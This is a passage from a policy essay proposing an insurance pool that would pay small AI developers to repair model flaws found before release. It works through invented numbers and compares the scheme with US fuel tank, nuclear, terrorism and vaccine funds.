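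Similar companies are more likely to use the same base model. If that model has a dangerous flaw, they will all need money from the pool at once. A pool that admits developers from other industries has the same problem, because most of them depend on the same few model providers. To spread the risk, the pool would have to limit how many of its members relied on each model, or buy reinsurance against the failure of any one model.

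### What competitors may agree among themselves

An AI mutual would bring competitors together to set prices and safety rules, which could violate antitrust law. Afroze wants lawmakers to exempt these mutuals from it and argues that shipowners' clubs have long had similar protection, though the clubs' history in Europe gives this argument less support.

In 1985 the European Commission exempted the clubs from its competition rules for ten years. When they applied to renew the exemption, the Commission objected to a rule that made it harder for shipowners to switch clubs by requiring them to keep paying the old club's rate for a year, the law firm CMS reported. The Commission granted a second exemption in 1999, but it ran out in 2009, and the law no longer allowed a third. The Commission opened an investigation in 2010 and closed it two years later because it did not find enough evidence to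 confirm its concerns, according to UK P&I Club's *European Commission closes investigation*. The clubs still planned to change their agreement.

The clubs kept sharing claims throughout. So an AI pool might share claims without antitrust immunity, but its legal position would be weaker if it stopped members from leaving for a cheaper rival. A rule that no member may release a model until it passes the pool's tests would also be an agreement among competitors to delay products. Developers would want clear permission for such a rule before joining.

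Antitrust law also protects small companies from large ones. If Google and OpenAI provided most of a mutual's money, they would expect most of the votes. They could then require tests and paperwork they already had the staff to handle. A $200,000 test would be a negligible expense for Google but would use up 5% of the pharmacy company's assets.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who are linked to AIUC, describes small AI vendors that buy insurance to win contracts with large customers and must adopt the safeguards that insurers require. If a vendor's largest competitors owned the insurer, they could keep the vendor out of the market by requiring safeguards it couldn't afford.

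A mutual doesn't need large companies in charge. The same three writers cite America's first fire insurance mutual, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It insured houses, encouraged people to build in brick, and helped improve firefighting equipment. Its members had a direct interest in their neighbors' precautions, because a fire in one wooden house could burn down the street.

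Large AI developers have a similar but weaker interest in the small companies that adapt their models. Under the European Union's new product liability law, the maker of a base model may have to pay all of a victim's damages if the company that adapted the model is bankrupt. It could be cheaper for the maker to help pay for the pharmacy company's $5 million repair than to risk owing the patients $30 million.

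## A pool for small AI developers, worked through with numbers

Most schemes proposed for AI would pay people a model has already harmed. A small developer that found a serious flaw before anyone got hurt would still have to pay for the repair. Of the four main American schemes for sharing large losses, only the fuel tank funds help with that kind of cost.

| | Nuclear | Terrorism | Vaccines (VICP) | Fuel tanks |
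|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Insurers, then all owners of large reactors | Insurers, then the government, which recovers money from policyholders | Vaccine buyers, through a tax | Fuel buyers, through a tax, and tank owners |
| Before or after the loss | Premiums before, assessments after | Premiums before, surcharge after | Before | Before |
| How size is treated | Same assessment for every large reactor, none for small ones | Deductible is 20% of an insurer's premiums | Tax depends on doses sold | Tax per gallon, usually a flat fee per tank |
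| What triggers payment | An accident that harms the public | An attack that the Treasury secretary certifies | A listed injury, or proof that the vaccine caused it | A confirmed leak |
| Who looks for faults | Owners, other utilities and the NRC | Nobody, under the program's rules | Manufacturers before approval, public agencies afterward | Owners and state inspectors |

A pool for small AI developers could copy the tank funds and pay when a member finds a fault. No such pool exists, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the pool has fifty members, each of which has $20 million and releases one new model a year.

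### Paying for the repair

Like the developer in the earlier example, each member faces a 10% chance of a flaw that would do $100 million of harm. A test costs $0.2 million and a repair costs $12 million. On its own, a member expects to lose $0.6 million if it doesn't test and $1.4 million if it does.

The pool offers discovery cover with a $2 million deductible. If a member's test finds a serious flaw, the member pays the first $2 million of the repair and the pool pays the other $10 million. Testing now costs the member $0.2 million plus a 10% chance of paying $2 million, or $0.4 million on average. The member expects to lose $0.6 million by not testing, so it tests. It also repairs any flaw it finds, because paying $2 million is much better than a 90% chance of losing $20 million.

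The member has only a small incentive to test. It would go back to not testing if the deductible were more than $4 million or the test cost more than $0.4 million.

A $2 million deductible would also be too high for the pharmacy company, which has only $4 million. If there is a 10% chance that its dosing fault exists, the company expects to lose $0.12 million by not looking for it. The simulated conversations cost almost nothing, but a 10% chance of paying the deductible has an expected cost of $0.2 million, so the company would not run them. It would run them if the deductible were less than $1.2 million. The pool could therefore set each member's deductible at 10% of its assets, which would be $0.4 million for the pharmacy company. If the company needed a test that cost $0.2 million, the pool would have to pay for the test too.

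Discovery cover should also pay for withdrawing a model, since some products aren't worth repairing. Colorado's tank fund does something similar. Owners normally pay the first $10,000 of a cleanup, but the state can waive this if they find the leak while removing tanks they do not replace, according to the Colorado Division of Oil and Public Safety's *Request for Waiver of Deductible Incentive* (2019).

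### Why developers would stay out

The pool's expected payout for each member is 10% of $10 million, so a fair contribution is $1 million a year, before running costs.

| Developer's choice | Contribution | Other expected costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and don't test | Nothing | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Stay out and test | Nothing | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Join and test | $1.0 million | $0.4 million | $1.4 million |
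| Join and don't test | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | $1.6 million |

A developer that has joined the pool does better if it tests, but it would do better still by never joining, because the pool spreads the cost of repairs without reducing it. Some founders might pay the extra $0.8 million to avoid a 3% chance of losing the company, but they would have to be very averse to that risk, since the extra cost is more than their expected loss.

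A developer that cares only about its average costs would pay at most $0.2 million to join, so someone else would have to pay the remaining $0.8 million. That spending would be worthwhile because testing and repair reduce society's expected cost per developer from $10.0 million to $1.4 million. But most of the benefit goes to people who will never learn that a model might have injured them, so nobody can ask them individually to contribute.

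Voluntary membership also causes adverse selection. Suppose half the developers have a 5% chance of a flaw and the other half 15%, and the pool charges each member $0.2 million. A safer developer expects to lose $0.3 million if it stays out, and testing would cost it $0.3 million even with discovery cover, so it has no reason to pay anything to join. A riskier developer joins because doing so cuts its expected loss from $0.9 million to $0.5 million. If only the riskier half joins, repairs cost an average of $1.5 million per member, and the pool needs $1.3 million per member from outside.

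Since 1988, Georgia has let tank owners choose whether to join its fund. In slides published with Khuong's *State of State Funds* (2025), the program's manager, Jay Kemberling, lists lower revenue as a weakness of this approach. Kemberling also sees it as an advantage that nobody would stay in the fund if the legislature took its money for other purposes.

The simplest solution is to make membership compulsory. Developers would then have to pay the $1.0 million whatever they did, so they would choose to test. But compulsory membership would raise each developer's expected costs by $0.8 million a year, or 4% of what it owns, and some would close or never start. The government would also have to stop developers outside the pool from selling their products. A law could bar makers of base models from licensing them to non-members, much as Michigan barred suppliers from filling uninsured tanks.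 Such a law would be hard to enforce against developers that adapt models anyone can download.

Customers could have the same effect if they bought only from members. Joining would be worthwhile if it brought in more than $0.8 million a year in extra profit. Hospitals and pharmacies have good reason to insist on membership, since injured patients may sue them too.

The problem of getting developers to join also disappears if each must carry $100 million of liability cover at a price that depends on testing. Not testing then costs a developer $3.0 million, much more than the $1.4 million it costs to join and test. The developer might test even without the pool, but discovery cover would protect it from a one-in-ten chance of having to pay $12 million.

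### Who could pay the other $0.8 million

A pool of fifty members needs $40 million a year from outside, or $8 million each if five large developers shared it equally. That is slightly less than the $10 million a year that Reti and Weil imagine each paying for catastrophe bonds. Large developers earn money from the companies that adapt their models, and they can prevent some flaws by improving those models. Unlike a flat levy, one that rose with the number of flaws traced to each firm's model would reward them for doing so. Large developers might recover the cost by charging small developers more for licenses, and would probably want a say in how the pool was run.

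A charge on use would spread the cost more widely. A tenth of a cent on each conversation would raise $40 million from 40 billion conversations. The vaccine tax has built a large reserve from small charges. But users of safe models would pay the same as users of dangerous ones, and conversations would be hard to count when people run a model on their own computers.

Taxpayers have a fair reason to contribute, because the public gets most of the benefit, and the sum is tiny compared with the federal budget. But the current administration has said it won't use public money to protect AI companies from liability, and a later Congress could cut the payment. A levy on the makers of base models has the strongest justification, since they can do something about the flaws, but a charge on use might be easier to introduce.

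Whoever pays, the pool needs a rule for when to stop collecting. Washington State's tank program starts collecting its petroleum tax when its account falls below $15 million and stops when it rises above $30 million. Large balances can tempt legislators, and Khuong, who reviewed 34 state funds for the EPA, lists their possible diversion as a concern.

### Members that take less care

Suppose a developer can save money by building its model carelessly, for instance by not checking its training data, and this raises the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 15%. Its fair contribution then rises to $1.5 million. If the pool cannot tell who has been careless, every member has to pay more.

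Discovery cover makes carelessness more attractive. A developer that stays out of the pool and does not test expects to lose an extra $0.3 million by being careless. A member that tests expects to lose only an extra $0.1 million, because carelessness raises its chance of paying the $2 million deductible by 5 percentage points. The pool bears the other $0.5 million of the expected loss. So a precaution that costs $0.2 million is worth taking outside the pool but not inside it.

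This cost would not cancel the benefit of testing. If every member were careless but found and repaired its flaws, society's expected cost would be $2.0 million per developer, compared with $10.0 million when developers are careful but don't test.

Raising the deductible would do little to solve the problem. At $4 million, carelessness would cost a member $0.2 million instead of $0.1 million, but the member would no longer gain anything by testing. The pool therefore needs other ways to encourage care, such as minimum standards for how members choose training data, record changes and test a model before release.

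The pool could also charge careless members more, if it had evidence of how each member works. Carelessness adds $0.6 million to the average cost of repairs, and the pool pays $0.5 million of that. If it charged careless members this $0.5 million, they would bear the full $0.6 million.

Washington's tank program has a system for collecting such evidence. Its annual fee ranges from $1,000 for a new tank to $2,500 for one more than 30 years old. Owners can reduce the fee by up to three-quarters by taking precautions, such as training their operators or keeping records of tests for leaks and corrosion. State staff visit sites at random to check that they have taken these precautions. If an owner refuses a visit, the Revised Code of Washington lets the agency expel the owner or refuse to pay claims. The program had reported only its first year of data by September 2025, so it is too early to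 know whether it prevents leaks.

### Rewarding the test, whatever it finds

A pool that bases contributions on risk has to avoid penalizing members for discovering that risk. Suppose a member's contribution rose by $1.0 million a year for three years after its test found a flaw. That would raise the average cost of testing by $0.3 million, to $0.7 million, and members would stop testing. A 10% increase in contributions for three years, like the surcharge that Zurich applied to tank owners after a cleanup, would raise the average cost by only $0.03 million.

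The pool could instead charge every member $1.4 million and return $0.4 million to those that run an agreed test. If every member tests, each pays the same as before. But not testing would cost a member $0.6 million more than testing, compared with $0.2 million without the rebate.

This follows the same principle as Pfaff and Sanchirico's proposal for higher fines on firms that have not investigated. They warn that such a rule gives firms a strong incentive to lie about whether they have investigated, so an AI pool would need to see the test itself. A member could still satisfy the rule with an easy test, so the pool should help design tests for each kind of product.

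Random checks would make cheating riskier. Suppose the pool tests one member in five each year. If it finds a flaw and the member had skipped its own test, the member pays the full $12 million for the repair. The expected cost of not testing rises from $0.6 million to $0.72 million. The checks would cost the pool $2 million a year, or $40,000 per member. A member that had honestly run the agreed test and missed the flaw would still pay only the deductible.

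Colorado has tried rewarding tank owners for testing. From 2016 to 2019, it waived the deductible if an owner tested certain equipment early and a failed test led to the discovery of a leak. The state reports 96 waivers, worth $960,000, under its waiver incentives. If the AI pool waived its $2 million deductible in the same way, testing would cost a member only $0.2 million. But the fair contribution would rise to $1.2 million, and a careless member would pay nothing toward the extra repairs it caused. A rebate for testing is better because it keeps the deductible.

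### When members share a base model

With fifty members, the pool expects to pay $50 million a year for five repairs. If the flaws are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the bill varies from year to year, is $10 million times the square root of 50 × 10% × 90%, or about $21 million. The bill exceeds $100 million in about one year in 100. If the pool started with a reserve of $50 million, it could almost always pay its first year's bill.

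Now suppose all the members have adapted the same base model, and every serious flaw comes from that model. On average, the pool pays nothing in nine years out of ten and $500 million in the other. The average payout is still $50 million a year, but contributions would take ten years to reach $500 million, and there is a 61% chance that the first bill would arrive before then.

| Source of members' flaws | Average yearly bill | Standard deviation | Chance of more than $100 million | Chance of $500 million |
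|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own work | $50 million | $21 million | 1% | Almost none |
| Three base models, each with about a third of members | $50 million | $87 million | 27% | 0.1% |
| One base model | $50 million | $150 million | 10% | 10% |

The case with three base models may be closest to reality, since most deployments depend on three providers. If members are divided among three models instead of all relying on one, bills of more than $100 million become more common, but the chance of a $500 million bill nearly disappears. In practice, some flaws would come from members' own fine-tuning, which would make the bills less extreme.

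A shared flaw is expensive to repair, but it is also the most worth finding, because fifty copies would do $5 billion of harm. One member's test can reveal the flaw to everyone, so the pool could run a common test of the base model for $0.2 million before members test what they have added. The repair may be cheaper too, because the base model's maker can correct the model once for all members. If each member then spent only $6 million adapting the corrected model, the pool's bill would fall from $500 million to $200 million.

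A government backstop could cover the largest bills. Suppose the pool pays the first $100 million in any year and the government pays the rest. If all the members use one base model, the government pays $400 million in one year out of ten, or $40 million a year on average. The fair contribution falls to $0.2 million, and joining and testing costs a developer $0.6 million, the same as staying out. A free backstop would then provide all the outside money the pool needs. If the flaws were independent, the backstop would hardly ever pay, and the pool would still need $0.8 million per member from another source.

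The government's money helps only members that look for flaws, and they still pay the deductible when they find one. Unlike a free backstop for liability insurance, this one would not lower costs for developers that don't look.

The government could lend the $400 million instead, as the British Treasury has promised to do for terrorism losses. Repaying the loan over ten years would add $0.8 million a year to each member's contribution, before interest. Small developers could avoid these payments by closing, and the remaining members would have to pay more.

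The maker of the base model could also cover some of the pool's costs. The pool could pay for members' repairs immediately, then bill the maker for any flaw that also appears in the original model. To identify these flaws, it would run the same test on the model before and after fine-tuning. This would not settle every case, because some flaws appear only when a developer's changes interact with a weakness in the original. The maker would also have to agree in advance to pay, or a law would have to require it, since standard licensing terms tend to limit what the maker owes.

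A pool with neither kind of backstop would have trouble buying one privately, because insurers may exclude losses caused by a faulty base model. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers cannot enforce such an exclusion without logs showing what went wrong. To bill the base model's maker, a pool would need similar logs from its members.

### Joining before testing

Developers must join before they test, for the same reason that ordinary insurers exclude known problems.

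Washington's tank program deals with this partly by making applicants declare any leaks they know about, under the Washington Administrative Code's *Application, enrollment, and fees*. It pays up to $2 million for a leak that begins after the owner joins. For an older leak, it pays up to $1 million and may try to recover the money. The code's *Financial assurance coverage* requires "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence" from an owner who disagrees with the agency about when a leak began.

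Dates would cause different problems for AI, because a flaw may have been in a model since its training, long before the developer joined the pool. The pool should therefore cover any flaw that the developer had not yet confirmed when it joined. If the pool treated the pharmacy engineers' suspicions as a known flaw, it would refuse to pay in a case where testing is especially valuable. But developers with worrying products would be the most eager to join if it ignored suspicions completely. The pool could admit these developers on condition that they test for the suspected problem immediately, and charge them somewhat more.

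### Confirming a flaw and approving the repair

The pool would need to check that a reported flaw was serious, because a member might exaggerate a minor fault to get other members to pay for an upgrade it already wanted. The pool should choose the expert who checks the flaw, since an expert the member hired might be too willing to agree. Good experts could be hard to find. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in Britain sell services for checking AI systems, but say that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body.

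The expert would also have to approve a repair plan and its price. Washington assigns a consultant to each cleanup and approves the work before it starts. Georgia has no fixed prices for cleanups, which makes more work for its staff but lets payments follow market conditions. The AI pool would probably have to do without fixed prices too, because any list of them would soon be out of date.

A dangerous product must not stay on sale during these checks. Khuong reports that the median time between the report of a leak and the start of cleanup was five months. An AI assistant could injure many people in that time. The pool should make members switch off the dangerous feature as soon as the expert confirms the flaw. It might have to pay for some of their lost sales, because members could otherwise delay reporting flaws.

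### Keeping secrets and warning others

Members may not report flaws if victims' lawyers can easily get the reports, and a court could override the pool's promise of confidentiality. A law could protect the reports, but only for members that repair the flaws they find. That condition could discourage a small developer from testing if it had to pay for every repair itself. With discovery cover, the developer would expect to repair any flaw it found.

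Confidentiality should not prevent the pool from warning people who are in danger or telling doctors what to look for. If the pharmacy assistant had already recommended harmful doses, the patients would need to know immediately, even if some of them then sued.

The pool should also warn every member that uses the same base model, without naming the company that found the flaw. A member that was warned and didn't fix the flaw would be much more likely to have to pay victims. If the pool refused to cover the flaw because the member knew about it, members would be better off not reading the warnings. So the pool has to pay for their repairs too, and a single report could lead to the full $500 million bill.

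Over time, the pool could use its records to develop better tests. Trout and colleagues describe how the Closed Claims Project used insurers' records of malpractice claims to develop new safety measures, which also reduced anesthesiologists' premiums. An AI pool could learn both from claims and from flaws that members found before anyone was injured.

### Paying victims of flaws that tests miss

The calculations so far assume that a test finds every flaw. If it misses one in five, a member that tests still has a 2% chance of selling a model with a serious flaw, so the pool can expect one such model a year among its fifty members. That model would do $100 million of harm, twice what the members contribute for repairs in a year.

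Washington's tank program pays for cleanups and injured people's claims from the same $2 million. If an AI pool did this, a single missed flaw could use up the money for everyone's repairs, so the pool should keep a separate fund for victims. Compensating all victims in full would take an average of $2.0 million a year for each member. The contribution for repairs would fall to $0.8 million, because members would find fewer flaws, but the total would still be $2.8 million. Outside payers would have to provide about $2.6 million of this for each developer. The victims of a missed flaw would then share $100 million, instead of at most the $20 million that the developer owns.

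A victims' fund could also undo the incentive to test. If it paid every claim and recovered nothing from the developer, skipping the test would cost a member nothing, while testing would still cost almost $0.4 million. The fund should therefore first pay victims in full, whether or not the developer had tested, and then try to recover the money from any member that had skipped the agreed test. If it succeeded as often as victims do in court, skipping the test would again cost the member an average of $0.6 million.
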